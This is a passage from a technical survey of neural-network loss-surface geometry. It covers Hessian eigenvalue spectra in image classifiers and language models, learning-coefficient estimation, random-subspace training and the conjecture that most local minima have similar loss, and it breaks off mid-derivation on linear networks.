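The following year, Sagun and colleagues varied the number of clusters. Their data had 100 dimensions and 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, one per class, and their networks had two hidden layers of 30 neurons, giving 4,022 to 5,510 parameters. They found as many outliers as classes, though this agreement depends somewhat on the counting rule. For one ReLU network with 20 clusters, cutting at the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues gives 4 outliers, while cutting at the largest ratio gives 21. Placing a threshold at the bend in the plotted eigenvalues gives a count within one of the number of clusters in 13 of 15 ReLU experiments. The researchers list no such threshold for tanh networks, and with 20 clusters the other two rules give 3 and 4 outliers.

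Sagun and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the data fixed, training on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with hidden widths of 10, 30, 50 and 70. The widest network had about seven times as many parameters as the narrowest, but the number of large eigenvalues stayed the same and their sizes barely changed. The additional eigenvalues all joined the bulk. Training with batches of 512 examples led to larger outliers than training with batches of 10, but not to more of them.

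Some eigenvalues stayed negative, even though training continued long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. They were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones, and their share of the total stayed about the same as the networks grew. Since the Gauss-Newton term G has no negative eigenvalues, the negative ones must come from the residual term R. Sagun and colleagues took their small size as a sign that R is small overall.

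### Spectra during training

Ghorbani and colleagues measured the Hessian spectra of much larger image classifiers throughout training. In ResNet-32, which has 460,000 parameters, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at random initialisation. They disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the training run. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, so at most 46 were not.

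The many eigenvalues near zero can also contribute much of the curvature. In a version of ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the sum of all eigenvalues' absolute values. Each of these directions is nearly flat, but there are so many that a step with equal components along all eigenvectors would encounter about as much curvature from them as from the outliers.

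Negative eigenvalues were small in the early studies but accounted for much more of the spectrum on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they contributed about 12% of the sum of squared eigenvalues at the end of training. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they contributed 41% of that sum and 49% of the sum of absolute values. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the earlier result came from small datasets, which a network can fit completely. On ImageNet, even much larger networks could not reach zero loss, so errors remain on many examples and R stays large. This explanation fits the formula for R, which weights each example's second derivatives by its remaining error. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the architectures differed as well as the data.

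The outliers depend on the architecture. Batch normalisation is a layer that shifts and rescales each neuron's signal using its mean and spread over the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues added it to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. In the networks without it, a few eigenvalues grew far larger than the rest, and almost 99% of the variation in the batch gradients lay in a few directions. Batch normalisation nearly eliminated both effects. The outliers came back when they computed the means and spreads over the whole dataset instead of each batch. That network also trained much more slowly, although its largest eigenvalue was about the same, so the largest eigenvalue alone does not determine how hard a network is to train.

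Papyan's VGG11 also has batch normalisation, yet its Hessian has clear outliers, about one per class. The two results conflict unless they were measured with different treatments of the batch statistics. The full-dataset experiment shows that changing this treatment can make outliers appear or disappear.

The sharpness of a trained network also changes with the learning rate. When Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the rate at step 40,000, the large eigenvalues of ResNet-32 shrank and stayed smaller. They had expected the reverse, since a smaller step allows gradient descent to settle in a narrower valley. A measured spectrum therefore describes one point on one training run, and two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can have quite different outlier eigenvalues.

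### What produces the outliers and the bulk

In Papyan's separate measurements of G and R for VGG11 trained on handwritten digits, the outliers of the Hessian appeared at about the same positions in the spectrum of G and were absent from that of R. Most of the bulk came from R, so R supplies most of the curvature outside the few outlier directions. Its eigenvalues are small next to the outliers, which explains how Sagun and colleagues could see only small negative eigenvalues even though R is not negligible.

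On test images, the spectrum of R was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, and its density fell off roughly as |λ|^−2.7. Simple random-matrix models predict a sharp edge instead, so they give the wrong number of intermediate-sized eigenvalues. During training on CIFAR-10, G grew until the fast early drop in training error ended, then shrank until it was negligible compared with R.

The outliers come from averages that G does not subtract. For cross-entropy, Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, writes G as an average over examples of Σₖ δₖδₖᵀ, where

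δₖ = √sₖ (∇fₖ − Σⱼ sⱼ∇fⱼ).

Here fₖ is the kth logit and sₖ is its probability. If a group of vectors has mean μ, the average of their outer products is μμᵀ plus their covariance. The matrix μμᵀ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, ‖μ‖², which can be far larger than any eigenvalue of the covariance. Each group of vectors with a large common mean can therefore contribute one outlier.

Late in training, each group corresponds to one true class. Once the network gives the correct class c a probability near 1, δ for the correct class is close to zero, and for every wrong class k it is roughly √sₖ(∇fₖ − ∇f_c). These vectors share the term −∇f_c, so they cluster around one centre for each true class. With C classes, Papyan could predict the C largest eigenvalues of G from the C centres alone with only small errors. This argument doesn't apply early in training, when the probabilities are still spread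 out. In ResNet50 on ImageNet, the vectors at first clustered by the logit k, then switched to clustering by the true class at around epoch 18.

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) divides the pattern more finely. The mean over all classes produces one very large outlier, and differences between the class means produce C − 1 smaller ones. Differences between the logits within each class produce a further C(C − 1), often so close together that they form a "mini-bulk". Variation between examples produces the main bulk of G. For ten classes, that makes 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues outside the main bulk. Papyan tested each attribution by subtracting the corresponding matrix and checking that the matching feature vanished from the spectrum. This is stronger evidence than the original match between the numbers of outliers and classes, because other mechanisms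 could also produce that match.

The outlier counts based on the number of classes are of little use for language models, which have one class per token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the formula C(C − 1) gives about 2.5 billion outliers, but a 1-billion-parameter model has only 1 billion eigenvalues. Papyan's analysis also assumes classes of equal size, whereas some tokens are far more frequent than others.

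### Language models

Granziol and Juarev published the first estimated Hessian spectrum of a language model with more than 100 billion parameters. Earlier work they cite reached 70 billion in 2025. They used OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and measured its loss on 64-token sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran ten Lanczos steps without re-orthogonalisation because the model was too large for them to store all the vectors. The estimated spectrum includes extremely large negative eigenvalues.

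Ten steps give at most ten nodes per probe, enough to show roughly how far the spectrum extends in each direction, but not to show the shape of the bulk or count the outliers. Having so few nodes does not cast doubt on the negative eigenvalues, because with exact products each node is the curvature along an actual direction. A negative node therefore proves that H has an eigenvalue at least that negative. Ghosts do not weaken this conclusion, since they only repeat eigenvalues.

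The Hessian-vector products themselves are more doubtful. Granziol and Juarev used a step size of ε = 10⁻⁴. If the probe has length 1, as in their error analysis, this step changes a typical weight of a 120-billion-parameter model by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size would round back to its old value. Their error bound covers rounding in the gradients but not in the shifted weights. Rounding of the weights may also explain one of their checks on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Its spectrum had clear outliers for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but looked like that of a random matrix at 10⁻⁵, where the shifts are again too small to change a weight near 0.02. The size of the negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-parameter model is therefore uncertain.

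If the negative eigenvalues are real, the model is not at a minimum of the loss on these sequences, and there was little reason to expect it to be. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data, and the loss on short pieces of Wikipedia is different from the loss minimised in training. Even at an exact minimum of the average loss over many texts, the loss on one kind of text can curve downwards in directions where the loss on the others curves upwards more strongly. Granziol and Juarev read the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised the articles, but they call the plot only indicative.

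Their experiments on Pythia are better controlled because they used text from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and full re-orthogonalisation. Using 30 times as many examples hardly changed the spectrum of the 160-million-parameter model. The spectrum of a 1.4-billion-parameter version also stayed much the same for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. These checks support the method for models of this size, but not for models nearly a hundred times larger.

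Negative eigenvalues also appear in smaller language models, where the measurement is more thorough. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the Hessian spectrum of Llama-3-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, using 200 probes of 100 steps each on 200,000 tokens. Positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally common in the transformer layers, but the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, had no negative ones. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* also finds negative eigenvalues and compares the spectrum's shape to those of image classifiers. The mixed signs resemble the ImageNet result more than the CIFAR-10 one, as expected for models that can't fit their data exactly.

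Li and colleagues measured the transformer layers separately from the embeddings, which leaves out the curvature that links the two. Such links can be strong. When Granziol and Juarev split the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model into 28 blocks, one per layer, and ignored everything between blocks, products computed with the result were wrong by 94% on average. Separate spectra for each part of a model can therefore represent the whole model poorly. However, if the loss curves downwards when only the transformer layers change, the full Hessian must also have a negative eigenvalue.

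*WinQ* is mainly about training with weights rounded to a few bits. Li and colleagues counted eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero, and found that the share of zeros rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps of 3-bit training. It reached 55% with 2 bits and 63% with 1 bit. These figures are not comparable with the 99.99% that Ghorbani and colleagues reported for ResNet-32. In *WinQ*, 100 nodes represent about a billion eigenvalues. A single node can carry much of the bulk's weight, and all of that weight counts as zero if the node is at 0.0009 but not if it is at 0.0011. Rounding also makes the loss piecewise constant, with no useful derivatives. Training therefore treats rounding as if it had slope 1, and the measured curvature is partly a product of that substitution.

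Even a perfect measurement would not determine which cutoff to use, because the size of an eigenvalue depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights that feed into a batch-normalisation layer leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the curvature in those weights by four. This rescaling alone can move a direction below a cutoff of 0.001, so that it counts as flat. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) partly addresses this problem when comparing language models of different sizes. It includes layer-by-layer scaling factors in the Hessian, so that each layer's contribution to the spectrum stays stable as the model grows. It also measures a preconditioned Hessian to account for how the optimiser rescales its steps in different directions.

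## When a near-zero eigenvalue is a direction of constant loss

Even an exactly zero eigenvalue does not guarantee that the loss is constant in that direction. The functions y² and y² + x⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. But every point on the x-axis is a minimum of y², while the only minimum of y² + x⁴ is the origin. The function y² − x⁴ also has this Hessian at the origin, but the origin is not a minimum. The three functions differ in their fourth derivative along x, which the Hessian at the origin does not include.

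An isolated minimum can be much flatter than that of x⁴. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a model with a single parameter w that blends two functions, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. If f₂ is the correct function, the squared error grows as w¹⁶. At w = 0.4 the error is less than a millionth of its value at w = 1, although w = 0 is the only minimum. A low-loss path can go a long way in such a direction before the loss exceeds the tolerance, but a path of exact minima can't move in that direction at all.

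Where sets of minima cross, the loss can also rise along a direction with eigenvalue zero. In the one-unit network with training answer 0, the minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Both eigenvalues are zero there, but the loss a²b²/2 rises in every direction except along the axes. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues is only an upper bound on the dimension of the set of minima. The two are equal in the generic case that Cooper's theorem covers.

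The simplest test is to move along a flat direction and measure the loss. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) did this in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* for networks with fewer than 500 parameters that solve a differential equation. At each of 500 steps, they computed the Hessian, found the eigenvector whose eigenvalue was closest to zero, and moved a distance of 1 along it. The path reached a distance of about 20 from its start, 2.5 times the length of the trained parameter vector, and the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹.

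They also found one reason for the flatness. The last hidden layer had 20 neurons, but only 11 of the functions these neurons computed were linearly independent under one form of the loss, and 13 under another. The output weights can therefore change by any amount in 9 independent directions in the first case, and 7 in the second, without affecting the output. The walk followed only the flattest direction at each point, so we can't tell from it how many of the other near-zero eigenvalues belong to directions of constant loss.

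### The learning coefficient

A more general approach measures how much room there is near a minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient λ in 2001 and made it the central quantity of singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models whose parameters are not uniquely determined by the function they compute. For small ε,

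V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant and the whole number m is called the multiplicity. The law holds for analytic losses, those that equal their own Taylor series near each point, which excludes networks with ReLU's corners. Lau and colleagues call λ the local learning coefficient when the volume is measured around one particular minimum. If m = 1, halving an already small ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying a point in the region takes λ more bits.

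At a non-degenerate minimum, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. For the loss y² on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, the region is a strip of length 2 and height 2√ε. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. For the loss y² + x⁴, the region's height is proportional to ε^(1/2) and its width to ε^(1/4), so its area is proportional to ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4.

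For x²y², the region |xy| ≤ √ε is a cross whose arms narrow towards their ends. Its area in the same square is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm arises where the arms meet, which is also where the set of minima is not a manifold.

| Loss | Minima | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | λ | Area with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | One point | 2, 2 | 1 | 0.0003 |
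| y² + x⁴ | One point | 2, 0 | 3/4 | 0.0035 |
| y² | A line | 2, 0 | 1/2 | 0.040 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | One point | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0.037 |
| x²y² | Two crossing lines | 0, 0 | 1/2, with m = 2 | 0.22 |

The learning coefficient alone does not determine the shape of the set of minima. In the table, a line, a single point and a cross all have λ = 1/2. At this threshold, the low-loss regions around the line and around the single minimum of x⁴ + y⁴ also have almost the same area.

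Together with the Hessian, however, λ does answer the question. Suppose the Hessian at a minimum has r positive eigenvalues and d − r zeros. Each positive eigenvalue contributes 1/2 to λ. In the remaining directions the loss can rise no faster than the fourth power of the distance, since a cubic term would make it fall on one side, so each of them adds at most 1/4. Hence

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

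The lower limit, r/2, is reached only if the minima form a manifold of dimension d − r, so that every direction with a zero eigenvalue is flat. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives the same value for this case, half the number of directions perpendicular to the manifold. If the value exceeds r/2, some of the directions with zero eigenvalues are not flat.

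Deep linear networks offer examples of both cases, which we can identify using Miki Aoyagi's exact formula for their lowest learning coefficient. For the network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 outputs, the formula gives 3,920. This is half the rank of the Hessian at a typical minimum (7,840), so all 1.79 million zero eigenvalues at that minimum correspond to flat directions.

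If two 100 × 100 matrices are trained so that their product is zero, all 20,000 Hessian eigenvalues are zero at the point where both matrices are zero. The formula gives λ = 3,750 there, whereas λ would be 0 if the loss were constant in all 20,000 dimensions. The minima near this point form sheets that meet at it. The largest sheet has dimension 12,500, and λ is half of the remaining 7,500.

Exact values of the learning coefficient λ are rare for networks with non-linear activations. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation. For networks with polynomial activations, Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves that λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group. The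 result requires a technical condition on every parameter setting that computes the function. Under this condition, redundancy lowers the coefficient no further than symmetry does.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For practical networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the average loss at randomly drawn points near the trained network θ*. Write K(θ) for the loss at θ minus the loss at θ*. They draw points with probability proportional to

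exp(−τK(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

A larger τ favours points with lower loss, and a larger γ keeps the points closer to θ*. The estimate is τ times the average of K.

To see why this works, we can ignore γ and suppose V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The volume between ε and ε + dε is proportional to ε^(λ−1)dε. If we weight each level by e^(−τε), the average of ε is exactly λ/τ, and multiplying by τ gives λ.

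The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much compute as a training step.

With finite settings, the result is a soft count of steep directions. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the formula for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature μ contributes

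½ · τμ/(τμ + γ),

which is near 1/2 when μ is far above γ/τ and near 0 when it is far below. The ratio γ/τ therefore acts as a cutoff, much like the one that decides which measured eigenvalues count as zero. The theory recommends τ = n/log n for n training examples. Lau and colleagues followed this in their experiments on deep linear networks, with γ = 1 and up to a million examples, which puts the cutoff near 0.00001.

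### Larger models and the reliability of the estimates

In those experiments, the estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Two years later, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 processor. Ji and colleagues cite work from 2026 on a model with 9 billion parameters.

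The language-model estimates are in the hundreds, for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Urdshals and colleagues call their own values unrealistic. They used γ = 300 and τ = 30, which put the cutoff at a curvature of 10. By the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature 0.1 then contributes about 0.005 instead of 0.5, and this alone could make the estimates far too low.

They tested the estimates by rounding each model's weights to evenly spaced values and finding the smallest number of intervals that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). But both increase during training, so part of the correlation reflects that shared trend.

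The predicted number of bits per weight does not match the experiment either. For the largest model, the theory predicts (λ/d)log₂(1/ε), or about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but rounding each weight to one of just two values already takes a whole bit. The formula is meant for very small ε, so this mismatch does not refute it, but the experiment supports only the ranking of checkpoints, not the estimated values.

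Lau and colleagues also rank the estimates for the image classifier ResNet18, where no exact value is known. A higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it didn't distinguish between them.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest coefficient of any global minimum, which is only a lower bound on the coefficient at a randomly chosen global minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed minima whose coefficients they could calculate, though for typical minima this was feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters. SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where many runs diverged. A variant that adapts the step size to each parameter was accurate over a wider range.

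When the step is too large, plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value with no warning. There is also no theoretical guarantee that the samplers work, because the standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks exceed it.

Ji and colleagues report more serious failures in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They measured its loss on a bracket-matching task at several training checkpoints, using a standard implementation's settings. The sampler typically moved the weights by about three times their usual size, and no run stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. Between 21 and 24 of the 24 estimates were negative, because the samples had drifted to where the loss was lower than at the trained weights. The model was not trained specifically on this task,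 and some checkpoints came from the very start of training, so many of these checkpoints were probably not minima. Keeping the samples close required a pull about 7,000 times the standard one, and the samples then reflected only the pull and not the loss.

Ji and colleagues therefore confined the samples to a fixed region and replaced the task loss with the divergence from the model's own predictions, which is zero at the trained weights. They also evaluated the quadratic approximation at the same points. Comparing the two is close to the test that λ and the Hessian rank would provide together, since any difference must come from higher derivatives. When weights moved by about 5% of their typical size, the true and quadratic values agreed to within 1.2%. At 15%, the true value was usually 1–10% higher. At 40%, the gap reached 60% in some layers, but there the samples had left the region again.

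At these settings the loss hardly affected the samples, so the results reflected the sum of all curvatures and contained little information about directions with almost no curvature. The sampler did not converge at values of τ high enough to reveal those directions. The experiment therefore does not show whether the near-zero eigenvalues in models of this size belong to flat or quartic directions.

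*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of the region itself instead of the rate at which it shrinks. This takes less compute, needs only a few samples, and does not require the network to be at a minimum.

### Training in random subspaces

Another way to gauge the size of the low-loss region is to restrict training to a random slice of parameter space, as Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed in 2018. They wrote the parameters as θ = θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the random starting point and P is a fixed random matrix with k columns. Training adjusts only the k numbers in z. The smallest k at which training reaches a chosen performance is called the intrinsic dimension.

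In a d-dimensional space, a random flat slice of dimension k typically meets another flat set of dimension s only if k + s ≥ d. So if training within such a slice succeeds with a small k, the set of solutions seems to have dimension at least d − k. Urdshals and colleagues cite an example in which training only 200 numbers adapted RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to a new task with 90% of the performance of full training.

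One weakness of this reasoning is that solution sets are curved, so a slice can miss them even when its dimension and theirs add up to that of the parameter space. In the network with two hidden units, the minima form a three-dimensional set in a four-dimensional space, but a random line through the origin meets that set only half the time, because on the other lines a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ is negative everywhere except at the origin.

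Training in a slice can also succeed without a large set of exact minima, because it only has to reach low loss. The function y² + x⁴ has a single minimum, but about one in five random lines through the point (0, 1) pass through points where its value is below 0.01. The required dimension k therefore depends on the target loss and the starting point, as Larsen and colleagues showed in 2021. Fine-tuning RoBERTa started from a network already trained on a large amount of text, so its figure of 200 reflects the distance to a nearby solution more than the dimension of the set of all solutions.

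### Learning inside and outside the outlier subspace

One can also use the Hessian to choose a subspace, rather than choosing it at random. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari et al., 2018) found that in image classifiers, the gradient soon lies mostly in the space spanned by the top Hessian eigenvectors, with as many eigenvectors as classes, and that this space changes little over long stretches of training. The paper concluded that gradient descent may happen mostly in this subspace. If so, the bulk would play almost no part in learning.

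Later experiments tested this by removing part of each update, an approach Song and colleagues used in 2024. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that, once ordinary training is under way, the loss stops falling if only the part of each update inside the outlier subspace is kept, but continues to fall as in normal training if only the bulk part is kept. The networks were small and trained on 5,000 images. Training with only the bulk part from the start often became unstable at higher learning rates.

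Both findings can be true at once, as in a narrow valley with a gently sloping floor. An example is the loss 50y² + 0.005(x − 10)² at the point (0, 0.1), where each term equals 0.5. The gradient is −0.1 along x and 10 along y, so 99.99% of its squared length lies in the steep direction. With a learning rate of 0.02, y alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, while x moves slowly towards 10, so updating only x eventually removes half of the loss, but updating only y never reduces it.

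A near-zero eigenvalue means that the slope hardly changes along a direction, but away from a critical point the slope may not be zero, so the loss can still change. If training reduces the loss by moving in the bulk, the loss is not constant throughout the bulk while the network is still learning.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" for a different set of directions, defined by the derivatives of the trained parameters with respect to the initial ones instead of by the Hessian. Its finding that a network restricted to the bulk cannot learn therefore doesn't contradict the Hessian result. A small change to the initial parameters along the directions in this bulk survives training almost unchanged, and training restricted to the remaining directions works about as well as normal training. This suggests that training has little effect along many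 directions, but these are not the same as the Hessian's bulk.

### Rescaling and what survives it

Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 against using the flatness of a network's minimum to explain its performance on new data, because the size of an eigenvalue depends on the scale of the weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights changes the curvature but not the function, just as moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) does in the one-unit network. Networks at a sharp minimum and a flat one can therefore compute the same function and have the same test error.

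A smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves the number of exactly zero Hessian eigenvalues at a minimum, but it can change the number below a cutoff. If the change has derivative matrix J, the Hessian H becomes JᵀHJ, which has as many positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as H.

The sizes still matter for training, because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate at which gradient descent can settle.

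A smooth, invertible change of coordinates also leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove that such a change multiplies the volume V(ε) by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which affects the constant C but not the exponent λ.

The practical estimates lack this invariance because the pull towards θ* depends on ordinary distance. With the settings Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, the quadratic formula gives about 0.08 for the one-unit network at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), although λ is 1/2 at both. Ji and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring each weight relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. This removes the effect of rescaling a whole matrix, but not the effect of rescaling single neurons.

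## Whether most local minima have similar loss

The claim that different minima have about the same loss grew out of an observation about training. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s were unreliable to train, whereas repeated runs of larger networks gave very similar results. One possible explanation is that large networks have many local minima but hardly any bad ones.

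### Three versions of the conjecture

The strongest version of the conjecture is that every local minimum is global, so a single spurious local minimum refutes it. A weaker version allows spurious minima as long as nearly all local minima have a loss close to the global minimum. The version that matters most in practice is that SGD reaches a near-global loss from ordinary random starting points.

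The claim that nearly all local minima have similar loss is hard to make precise for an overparametrised network. Its minima form continuous sets, so there are infinitely many low-loss minima and, if any high-loss minima exist, often infinitely many of those too. Which kind is more common then depends on how one weights them.

The losses of a network's local minima also do not by themselves determine the loss that training reaches. Sun and colleagues split the gap between a run's loss and the global minimum into two parts: how much further the loss would fall if training continued forever, and how far above the global minimum it would end up. The absence of bad local minima limits only the second part. Conversely, SGD can reach a low loss on a surface with many bad minima if it rarely encounters them.

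### Saddles of random functions

The best-known argument that local minima with high loss are rare comes from the statistics of random functions. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, took it from a 2007 analysis by Bray and Dean. The index of a critical point is the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. Bray and Dean showed that for a random Gaussian function of N variables, higher critical points have a higher index, with exceptions becoming exponentially rare as N grows.

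The spectrum of random matrices explains this. A large symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries has eigenvalues whose histogram is a half circle centred at zero. At a critical point of a random function, the Hessian's histogram has the same shape, but its centre is further to the right at points where the function's value is lower. If the centre is half a radius to the right of zero, about 20% of the eigenvalues are negative, so the point is a saddle. At a local minimum, the whole half circle has to lie to the right of zero, which happens only near the bottom of the function's range.

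Applying this to networks requires assuming that their loss surfaces resemble random functions. Dauphin and colleagues tested this assumption on small networks trained on images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They searched for critical points using Newton's method, which can converge to critical points of any index. They started the searches from points along training runs and, for handwritten digits, also from random parameter settings. The critical points they found lay along a curve on which loss rises with index, as Bray and Dean's result predicts. However, the distribution of eigenvalues was not a half circle and had a large peak at zero.

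### Searches that stop on a slope

That peak makes the search method less reliable. Newton's method approximates the gradient by a linear function of position and steps to where the approximation is zero. Practical versions accept only steps that make the gradient smaller. They can stall where the gradient points along a direction of zero curvature, because a small step in that direction hardly changes the gradient.

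*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) uses a function of one variable to show how a search for critical points can fail. The function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has slope x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2 the second derivative is zero and the slope has a local minimum of about 3.3. A search that tries to shrink the slope can settle there, even though it is not a critical point.

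Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on a small network that compresses and reconstructs images of digits. Only 14% ended at likely critical points. Another 28% ended in regions like the one around √2, where almost the whole gradient lay in directions of near-zero curvature, and the rest had not converged. Yet when they plotted loss against index for points from these searches, most of which were not critical, they got the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. The likely critical points did not fit this curve, because they had few negative eigenvalues but the same loss as a network with all parameters set to zero.

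Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical, so nobody can tell whether the points they found were critical. Bray and Dean's result about random functions still stands, but Dauphin and colleagues' measurement, the main early evidence linking it to neural networks, does not establish that link. Frye and colleagues also found one bad local minimum, in a network large enough to fit its 50 randomly labelled images.

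### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the resemblance to random functions from the form of the network itself. They considered a ReLU network with one output and H layers of weights, and simplified it as follows:

1. Write the output as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input through one neuron per layer to the output. If all its neurons are active, it contributes the input multiplied by the H weights along the way. Otherwise it contributes nothing.
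2. Replace the input on every path with an independent normal random number, although in a real network all paths from one pixel carry the same value.
3. Assume that every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input, and average over this randomness. The ReLUs then disappear.
4. Assume that the network needs only Λ distinct weights, where Λ is the Hth root of the number of paths, and that every ordered product of H of them occurs equally often.
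5. Fix the mean square of the weights at 1, which confines them to a sphere.

For two common losses, after a further independence assumption in one case, what remains is, up to constants,

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁}⋯w_{i_H},

where each index runs from 1 to Λ and the X's are independent normal variables. This is the energy function of a spherical spin glass, a model that physicists use for magnets with disordered spins. The simplification is drastic. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 20,100 weights and a million paths. The model has 100 weights, and a million independent random numbers in place of 100 inputs.

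Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already worked out where the critical points of this function lie when Λ is large. The global minimum is near −ΛE₀, for a constant E₀ that depends on H. With overwhelming probability, every local minimum lies in the band between −ΛE₀ and −ΛE∞, where

E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H).

Critical points above the band are saddles, and their number of downhill directions grows with Λ. For H = 3, E∞ is about 1.633, and solving the formula for the expected number of minima gives E₀ ≈ 1.657. Since the average of L is zero, all local minima lie within the lowest 1.5% of the surface's depth. On average there are roughly e^(0.013Λ) local minima, or about half a million for Λ = 1,000.

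The lowest layer of the band contains only local minima, the next also contains saddles with one downhill direction, and so on. Any path between two isolated minima has to cross a saddle, so minima in the lowest layer lie in separate components of the sublevel set until the threshold reaches the second layer. The model therefore predicts isolated minima with similar loss. It does not explain the low-loss paths that later experiments found between trained networks.

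Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the formula no longer contains the training labels, so a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels would have the same loss surface. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLU, but they also call the original assumptions very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin-glass-like functions as tractable settings for studying gradient descent, instead of deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses.

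Choromanska and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks on shrunken images of digits, with a single hidden layer of between 25 and 500 neurons. The wider the networks, the more closely their test losses clustered, even after rescaling. This supports the version of the conjecture about training, but it does not test for the band, because the model has no band when there is only one hidden layer. In that case H is 2, and the model's loss is a quadratic function on a sphere, whose only local minima are two opposite points with equal loss.

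### A theorem for linear networks

Kawaguchi kept a version of the third step, in which each path is active with a fixed probability regardless of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness turns the ReLU network into a linear one, and for linear networks the strongest version of the conjecture is a theorem. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and those of Y the answers, and train weight matrices W₁ to W_H with the loss

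½‖W_H ⋯ W₁X − Y‖².

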